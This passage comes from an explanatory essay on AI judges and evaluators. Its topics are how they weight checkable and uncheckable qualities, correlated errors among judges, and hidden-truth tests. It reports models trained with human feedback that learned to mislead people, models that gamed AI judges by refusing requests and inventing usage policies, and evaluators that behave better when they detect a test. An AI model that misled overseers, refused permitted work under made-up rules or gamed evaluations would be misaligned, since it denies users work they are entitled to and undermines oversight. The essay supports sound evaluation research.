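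The model also assumes that the trade-off stays equally steep however far the company pushes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when all the parts compete for limited resources. In their example, the designers of a website that ranks content care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The overall value is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers optimise only revenue and engagement.

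For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can go below 0. Shifting attention toward revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. Further optimisation pushes revenue and engagement up to about 7.1 each and the other two down to 0, so the total falls to about 14, lower than at the start. Someone who tested the ranking early would have seen a real improvement.

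Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed measure that leaves something out eventually makes people worse off, provided the omitted part can get bad enough. In their model, people can avoid this by updating the measure at regular intervals as the situation changes. But updating it requires somebody to notice which part has become scarce, which is hard when nobody checks that part.

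### Measuring the weights that AI judges use

Developers don't set $k$ directly in an AI evaluator, but they can estimate its weights from its verdicts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did this for 21 AI judges, using 50,013 pairs of answers to the same request. They asked each judge which answer was better overall. In separate questions, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy or factual accuracy. They asked about each attribute twice, with the answers in both orders, and used a judgement only if the judge picked the same answer both times. They then fitted

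$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_a w_a d_a)}},$$

where $d_a$ is 1 if the judge consistently finds more of attribute $a$ in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_a$ indicates how much the attribute influences the verdict, and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose the software company's evaluator finds that patch A does better on the tests and patch B is easier to read. With $b=0$ and weights of 2 for tests and 0.5 for readability, the evaluator chooses A with a probability of 82%. If both weights were 2, it would be equally likely to choose either patch.

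Cao and colleagues found that each judge's weights were stable when fitted on different halves of the data but varied between judges, with an average correlation of about 0.61. One version of Google's Gemma model weighted following instructions above correctness, and another weighted empathy above correctness. Even when two judges agreed on every attribute that both had judged consistently, with at least 20 such attributes, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

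Judges disagree only partly because they weight attributes differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, but that figure leaves out inconsistent answers. When Cao and colleagues asked each question only once, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners, roughly 77% of the time for both. When judges chose different winners, their agreement was also low on some of the attributes that matter most, such as factual accuracy (64%) and whether the final answer was correct (66%).

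Once the weights are known, developers can change them without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to reference labels, which record the answer that each dataset treats as better. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Refitting the weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they compared when they used 256 labels from each dataset, but fine-tuning was better for three of the four when they used all the training labels.

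The circularity objection also applies here, in a narrower form. The reference labels were human preferences, AI preferences or a benchmark's own choices, and these reward different things. Choosing the wordier answer matched the labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. If the company fitted its evaluator's weights to sales figures, goodwill would get no weight of its own, however well the evaluator judged it. To find a better weight, the company needs some labels that reflect the whole outcome. A few hundred may be enough, which is about what an audit sample can supply when a check is possible but costly. If the unchecked part can't be checked at all, someone has to choose its weight instead of fitting it to labels.

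*Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 64 evaluators, gives further evidence that evaluators can underuse information they contain. On pairs of answers designed to mislead, a small probe that read an evaluator's internal activations agreed with people more often than the evaluator's own verdict did, so the information was present even when the verdict was wrong. This advantage largely disappeared on tasks where the evaluator followed a rubric and superficial features of the answers didn't predict the human labels. It is also unclear whether the evaluators used this information at all to reach their verdicts, so the result suggests misweighting but doesn't establish it.

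### Ten favourable reports with a shared assumption

A verdict can also combine several pieces of evidence about one question instead of several parts of an outcome. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a verdict can be badly wrong even if no piece of evidence is mistaken. They imagine an AI system that writes ten research papers, each providing evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they could all be misleading for the same reason. They give no figures for this example.

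Suppose each report has a 90% chance of being favourable if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A favourable report is then three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If ten reports are independent, ten favourable ones are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times as likely, so someone who began with even odds should be almost certain that the system is safe.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten reports share a false assumption that makes every one of them favourable regardless. The ratio becomes

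$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1} \approx \frac{0.414}{0.100} \approx 4.1.$$

Someone who began with even odds should now think the system has about a 20% chance of being unsafe, instead of about 1 in 59,000. The 0.1 for the shared assumption makes up almost all of the denominator, because ten independent reports would almost never all be wrong.

Two favourable reports would give a ratio of about 4.6, so ten are weaker evidence than two. Sound reports on a safe system would all be favourable only 35% of the time, so a perfect record is a sign that something is wrong with the reports. If one of the ten were unfavourable, the case for safety would be stronger, because the false assumption would have made all ten favourable. The effect is smaller if the assumption makes each report favourable with a probability of 95% instead of certainty. Nine favourable reports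 out of ten then give a ratio of about 12, and ten out of ten give about 6.

Gunn et al. (2016) calculated this effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed a small chance that the police ran the line-up badly, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If that chance is 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If it is 1 in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn et al. also mention an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict.

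Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such dependence: AI systems with the same training, human reviewers with the same blind spots, and research with the same methods. They add that dependence can appear suddenly. If a new system learns to do something that many papers had assumed impossible, all of those papers fail together.

One possible remedy that Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to ask an AI system to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then the verdict depends on its choice. Another is to map which conclusions rely on which assumptions, as some engineers do when they argue that a system is safe. They also suggest having an AI system write a few new papers that condense a large body of work, then scoring them on how well another system can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer overlapping results to combine. But if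 the original papers all shared a false assumption, the new ones could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and still be wrong.

### How many opinions a panel of AI judges is worth

People often ask several AI judges and count their votes to make a verdict look more secure. The formula that reduced a thousand forecasting questions to about 20 independent ones also applies to judges. If ten judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.21, their votes are equivalent to $10/(1+9\times 0.21)$, or about 3.5, independent votes.

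*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges built from five small models. In up to 28% of comparisons between two sets of answers, one set came out significantly better when the judges' votes were treated as independent, but not when each question was counted only once.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding small models to a panel of frontier models roughly doubled the number of independent votes, but the small models were wrong more often, and the mixed panel's majority verdict was right slightly less often than that of the three frontier models (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

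In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli estimates that only a small part of this shortfall arises because some questions are harder for every judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much.

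Both studies could measure shared errors only because they had reference answers, and the company has none for goodwill. Hossain and colleagues warn against relying on the average correlation alone. If a few judges on a panel share a weakness, the average can fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

### Using a mixed verdict

When an outcome is mixed, the safest approach is to ask the evaluator to report each part separately and let whoever is responsible for the decision weight them. The preschool evaluator might report gains of 3 points in vocabulary and $450 a year in earnings, and a favourable impression of how the children feel. Two councillors who disagree about the programme can then see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what matters, which a single score of 8 out of 10 would conceal.

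Each part should come with a note of how, if at all, anyone checked it. The vocabulary figure could come from a lottery with several hundred children, and the earnings figure from old records that may no longer apply. The note on the judgement about the children's feelings should say that nobody checked it. The verdict should also list the assumptions that several parts share. If the earnings estimate is calculated from the vocabulary gain, the two figures are not separate reasons to fund the programme.

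When reports share an assumption, it also matters what researchers check next. In the example of the ten reports, an eleventh favourable report would lower the ratio from 4.1 to 3.8. If researchers instead tested the shared assumption and reduced the chance that it skewed every report from 10% to 1%, the ratio would rise to about 35.

The last precaution is to limit how strongly the total score determines which option is selected. The winning option's score is usually too high, because selection favours options that the evaluator overrates. At $k=0$, the highest-scoring of 100 website changes scores 2.51 but is worth 1.76. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives an upper limit on this kind of overstatement for a panel of evaluators. The limit is lower when the evaluators' errors are less correlated, but this doesn't protect against an unnoticed bias that they all share.

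If the neglected part can be checked but checking takes effort, using the evaluator to make a shortlist works much better than using it to pick the winner. Suppose the company uses the evaluator that ignores goodwill to choose ten finalists from the 100 changes. It then measures the goodwill effect of those ten and adopts the one with the best total. On average, that change is worth about 2.7 and raises goodwill by about 0.8. Checking the ten finalists therefore helps about as much as improving the evaluator from $k=0$ to $k=0.5$.

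If nobody can check goodwill, choosing at random among the ten finalists limits the damage to goodwill but gives up some sales. In the model, goodwill falls by 0.52 instead of 0.75, and the total drops from 1.76 to 1.21. Whether this is better depends on how much goodwill is worth and whether the trade-off gets steeper at the extremes. A company that has never measured goodwill doesn't know either, so it should be most reluctant to adopt the top-scoring change when a mistake would be hard to undo.

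## Testing whether an evaluator has inherited the bias

The software company can test whether its evaluator neglects readability. It can measure how well the evaluator judges any outcome that somebody can eventually check. Missing competence, substitution and misweighting produce different patterns of mistakes, so each needs its own test.

### Comparing quickly and slowly checked questions

An evaluator with missing competence should do much worse on questions that its training left out. Suppose the company asks it whether each of 250 patches passes its tests, and whether another programmer managed to modify each of 250 others. Suppose it is right about tests 85% of the time and about modification 75%.

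If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions of each kind. For 85% and 75%, this is about 247. Telling 85% from 80% takes about 900. Small tests easily miss a gap. If an evaluator scores 80% on both kinds but the company asked only 50 questions of each, the true gap could still be as large as 16 points in either direction.

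The correct answers in the two sets also need the same share of yes and no. If 85% of the patches pass their tests, an evaluator that always predicts a pass scores 85% without reading anything. The company can avoid this by choosing patches so that half the correct answers in each set are yes.

Unequal difficulty is harder to deal with because, as Kordi and colleagues found, people are poor judges of what is hard for a model. The company can give the same questions to experienced programmers and have them answer without running the checks. If the programmers score 84% on tests and 74% on modification, the modification questions are probably just harder. If they score 84% on tests and 83% on modification, the evaluator lacks something the programmers have.

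The company can also test the model as it was before evaluator training. Suppose it scored 72% on tests and 74% on modification. In that case, training added 13 points on tests, the property the company checked, and 1 point on modification. Comparing these gains removes any initial difference in difficulty, though one kind of question may still have been easier to improve on.

Answers that leak into the training data can hide the bias, because questions whose outcomes take a long time to check tend to be old. If the company uses five-year-old patches from a public project, the model's training data may include later complaints about them. The evaluator would then appear better at judging readability than it will be on new patches. Forecasting tests can have the same problem when the training data covers the events to be predicted.

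If the evaluator does equally well on both sets, and the test was large enough to rule out a gap that matters, the company can rely on its judgments about modification as much as its judgments about tests for similar patches. If the evaluator does worse on modification and the programmers don't, it needs training on more modification trials, or programmers should judge readability instead.

### Keeping the truth from the trainer

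Substitution is harder to spot, because the answers are consistent and plausible. A hidden-truth test uses questions whose answers the tester knows and the people who train the evaluator don't. Questions about drug interactions are one possibility, since pharmacists can settle many that most people get wrong:

1. Developers collect questions with four possible answers each and ask pharmacists for the right ones.
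2. People without medical training mark the answers they find most convincing, and developers train the evaluator on those marks.
3. The developers set aside 100 new questions on which most untrained people prefer the same wrong answer.
4. They compare the evaluator's answers to these 100 questions with both the pharmacists' answers and the popular ones.

An evaluator that knows some pharmacy and uses it will mostly agree with the pharmacists. One that knows none and guesses on 100 questions with four answers each will pick the right answer about 25 times, the popular wrong answer about 25 times, and one of the other two about 50 times. If it picks the popular wrong answer 85 times, it has learned to predict what people believe. When each question has only two answers, it is harder to distinguish guessing from predicting what people believe, because the only wrong answer is also the popular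 one.

Testers can also use research that finishes after a model's knowledge cutoff, since neither the model nor its trainers can know how the experiments will turn out. The testers only have to wait. They should score the evaluator against a result, such as whether a finding held up when another laboratory repeated the experiment. Reviewers' opinions of the finished paper are a weaker standard, because an evaluator could match them by learning what reviewers like.

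### The 2024 study of convincing wrong answers

The best-known hidden-truth experiment is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people are likely to approve of. The study distinguished whether an answer was correct, whether a person judged it correct, and what score the model received in training.

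In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. During training, reward models that imitated human judgements scored the story answers. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, but a program only had to pass the two simplest to be rewarded, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

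| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model built for the story task, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. The trained models contradicted themselves less often when arguing for wrong answers, and the evidence they invented was more believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of.

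When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The researchers also tested a probe similar to one that had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

### What later work found

The story results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have identified correct answers.

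Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, they saw the same pattern as the original study, with accuracy slipping as the training score rose. When they restored the full stories and switched to a newer model that could read them, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They then cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the training score rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on other details of the setup as well as on the missing text.

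Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human readers or retrain the programming model, though its training had cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they don't think the original study shows much about whether, or how strongly, models act on that incentive under standard RLHF. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward models because real reviewers have no time to read long documents.

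That defence is reasonable for the reward models but not for the model in training. An evaluator of preschools would have recordings, reports and everything it had read about children, while its trainers would not know how a child feels. A good hidden-truth test reproduces this by giving the model all the evidence and hiding the answer only from the trainers. In the story task the model lacked the evidence too, so it could only get better at persuasion. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs is less disputed, because most of those problems were complete.

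A more recent experiment shows what can go wrong when another AI judge's opinion serves as the hidden truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models to get high scores from those judges, and then used gpt-oss-120b to score the trained models' outputs.

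When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the design worked as intended. Their scores for the trained models kept rising while the large judge's scores began to fall. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the trained models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate.

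GPT-4.1 also scored these answers highly, though it had supplied none of the training scores. On a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of their comparisons. People might well have seen through the trick, but Liu and colleagues studied only AI judges. A tester who uses a second AI system as ground truth should at least read a sample of the answers that system scores highest.

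### Cases where the signal and the outcome disagree

Testing for misweighting requires cases where one option does better on the checkable part but the other has the better true outcome. The company could search its records for pairs of patches to similar problems where patch A passed more tests but patch B took fewer total hours to fix and maintain over the next two years. Suppose it finds 100 such pairs, and the evaluator rates A higher in 80 of them.

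The company should then ask a separate question about the same pairs: which patch is easier to modify? The answers show which form of the bias is responsible:

- If the evaluator mostly picks B, it recognised the difference but gave it too little weight.
- If it picks A and B about equally often, it can't judge readability, so the problem is missing competence.
- If it mostly picks A, it is probably treating test results as a sign of readability, which is substitution.

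The evaluator's error rate on these 100 pairs is a poor guide to its error rate in general. If the tests favor the patch that later needed less maintenance in 900 of 1,000 pairs, an evaluator that looks only at tests is right 90% of the time overall but wrong on all 100 of these pairs. Luck also distorts the selection. Some patches needed little maintenance only because nobody happened to need a change in that part of the program, and even an ideal evaluator would have preferred the other patch.

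The company can avoid the problem of luck by making the pairs itself, editing one patch so that the two versions differ in a single respect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method on scientific claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. In the sentence "The drug may reduce fever in adults," replacing "adults" with "people of all ages" widens the claim, and deleting "may" makes it firmer. Both edits should change a judge's verdict on whether the claim goes beyond the evidence, but moving "in adults" to the front should not.

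Three people read 478 edits and judged which ones made a sentence claim more, and the study kept only the edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect. Seven AI judges then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each judge, chosen so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit.

On average, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim wider (38.3%) than when it made a claim firmer (26.2%). Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges may do better. Some judges may also have detected a change but had grades too coarse to reflect it.

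These judges were consistent but not very sensitive to what they were judging, and a test that only repeats questions or reorders answers would not have revealed this insensitivity. But the study doesn't show a preference for checkable faults, because its edits didn't vary in how easy they were to check. A reader can find a wider claim or a firmer one in the same way, by comparing the sentence with the evidence.

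Chen and colleagues also found that surface features such as length and punctuation can reveal which answer a test counts as better. In four public collections of paired answers, a simple predictor that used only such features picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs. In one collection, whose designers had tried to stop models from winning with longer answers, the shorter answer was preferred 59.7% of the time. Before crediting an evaluator with judgement, a tester should check how well such a simple rule does on the same cases.

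A small change to the design would test for the inherited bias. The tester takes a sound research report and makes two flawed copies. One has a wrong total in a table, which anybody can check by adding up the column. The other has a conclusion that the data don't support, which takes an expert an hour to notice. Experts confirm that the two flaws are equally serious. If, across many such reports, the evaluator takes off 1.5 points for the wrong total and 0.3 for the unsupported conclusion, it gives more weight to the flaw that is easier to check. The tester can then ask the evaluator whether the conclusion follows from the data, which shows whether it missed the flaw or noticed it and gave it little weight.

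### AI and human peer review

Conferences and journals have thousands of papers that people have already judged, so they seem a good place to look for a preference for checkable faults. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The models' training text ended before the papers were submitted, and the models couldn't search the web. The conference had accepted a third of the papers as talks and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest.

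All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none rated talks higher than posters. This comparison favors the humans, because the conference's decisions rest partly on their ratings. The study also compared each model's single score with the average of several people's scores, and an average can capture finer differences.

The models complained more often than the human reviewers about missing comparisons with earlier methods, and less often about computing costs. This difference doesn't show that the models prefer checkable faults. A missing comparison is easy to spot in a paper's tables, but computing costs are at least as easy to check. Testing for such a preference would require rating each criticism by the work needed to confirm it, and the study grouped criticisms only by topic.

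Other comparisons have found other biases. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, rate 232 submissions to the 2025 conference. Its ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.42, but it was much too lenient. Of the papers that people had scored below the acceptance threshold, it scored only 4.3% below it. A stricter threshold partly corrected this. Human scores also predicted later citations better than any of the AI methods did, though citations are a slow and partial check because they measure attention as well as quality.

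*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) collected AI quality scores for 73,489 articles in health and life sciences. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work on surveys, patients and students. Words such as "statistically" and "significant" were more common in the low-scoring articles, which doesn't fit a simple bias toward numbers, although the higher scores for laboratory topics might suggest a bias toward the measurable. Scores also varied with style. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring summaries and 39.1% of the lower-scoring ones.

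Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so real differences in quality could explain some of the pattern. A second model favored somewhat different topics, which means at least one of the two is biased. None of these three studies was designed to separate checkable faults from uncheckable ones, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

### Automated researchers that optimise safety benchmarks

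The same question arises when AI systems do research and their success is measured by a benchmark. In August 2026, Anthropic's research blog published a large study of such research, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. For each of ten known failures of AI models, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it.

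Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of its method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored that model on three to five benchmarks and returned the results. The agents saw one another's scores and continued for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

Each benchmark score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1 counted as 0.5. The study combined the scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 combine to about 0.25 rather than 0.3, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. This is a sensible guard against misweighting the things the benchmarks measure, but it can't account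 for anything they don't measure.

For each failure, the study also kept one measure hidden from the agents:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the hidden measure used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Another dataset, with repeated pressure |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A new kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in its data | Tasks that involve using tools |
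| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert advantage | Other games from the same collection |
| Deception | Says what it privately treats as false | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Other scenes and occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | A different privacy law |
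| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure when it doesn't know | Science questions |

The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden measure for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise, so the variety of the checks affected what the training taught.

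The agents also did better than people on all seven failures for which 28 safety researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is somewhat too high because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

One result fits the circularity objection well. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but didn't reward methods for preserving these abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten comparisons, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, and the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Several comparisons share a starting model, so they aren't fully independent, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Instruction following, which the study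 judged only as pass or fail, seems to have declined toward the level at which a method would have been rejected.

The hidden measures show that improvement on some measured examples of a failure carried over to other measured examples, but they don't show what happened to failures that nobody has a benchmark for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the agents would have nothing to work toward on those failures. The conversations are a broader test, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both led and scored them. It comes from the same company as the agents and may share some of their blind spots.

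In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and brought its safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This training targeted such conversations directly instead of keeping them as a hidden test. The result therefore shows that AI models acting as researchers can raise this score quickly, but it is weaker evidence of general improvement than the hidden measures were.

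### How far to trust a pass or a fail

An evaluator that recognises a test can behave better during it than in ordinary use. The tester can present the same reports once as routine work and once as part of an audit, then compare the verdicts. Differing verdicts are a clear warning. If the verdicts match, the evaluator may still have recognised the test both times, so it's safer to slip test cases into real work without changing the format. In experiments on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any training method that made a model more likely to notice it was being evaluated.

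Repeated use makes a test less reliable even if no evaluator recognises the questions. Suppose a developer tries 20 evaluators on the same 250 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 75%. The best of them will score about 80% by luck. If the developer keeps that one and reports 80%, the figure is too high because the same test was used to choose the evaluator. A second set of questions that played no part in the choice would give an unbiased estimate.

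A hidden-truth test is also easier to pass than it looks. Pharmacists know the answers to the test questions, so somebody has written most of them down, and the model has probably read them. An evaluator that reports the truth about drugs because it was easy to find may still fall back on what sounds right when no source records the answer, as with whether Mia enjoyed her mornings at preschool.

When nobody can check an outcome, these tests are better at exposing a bias than at ruling one out. If an evaluator prefers popular mistakes even where textbooks contradict them, the council has little reason to trust it about Mia. A pass means more when people can check the outcome slowly or at some cost, because the test can then use the outcome itself. The company should still repeat the test whenever it retrains the evaluator or starts using the evaluator's scores to train another model.
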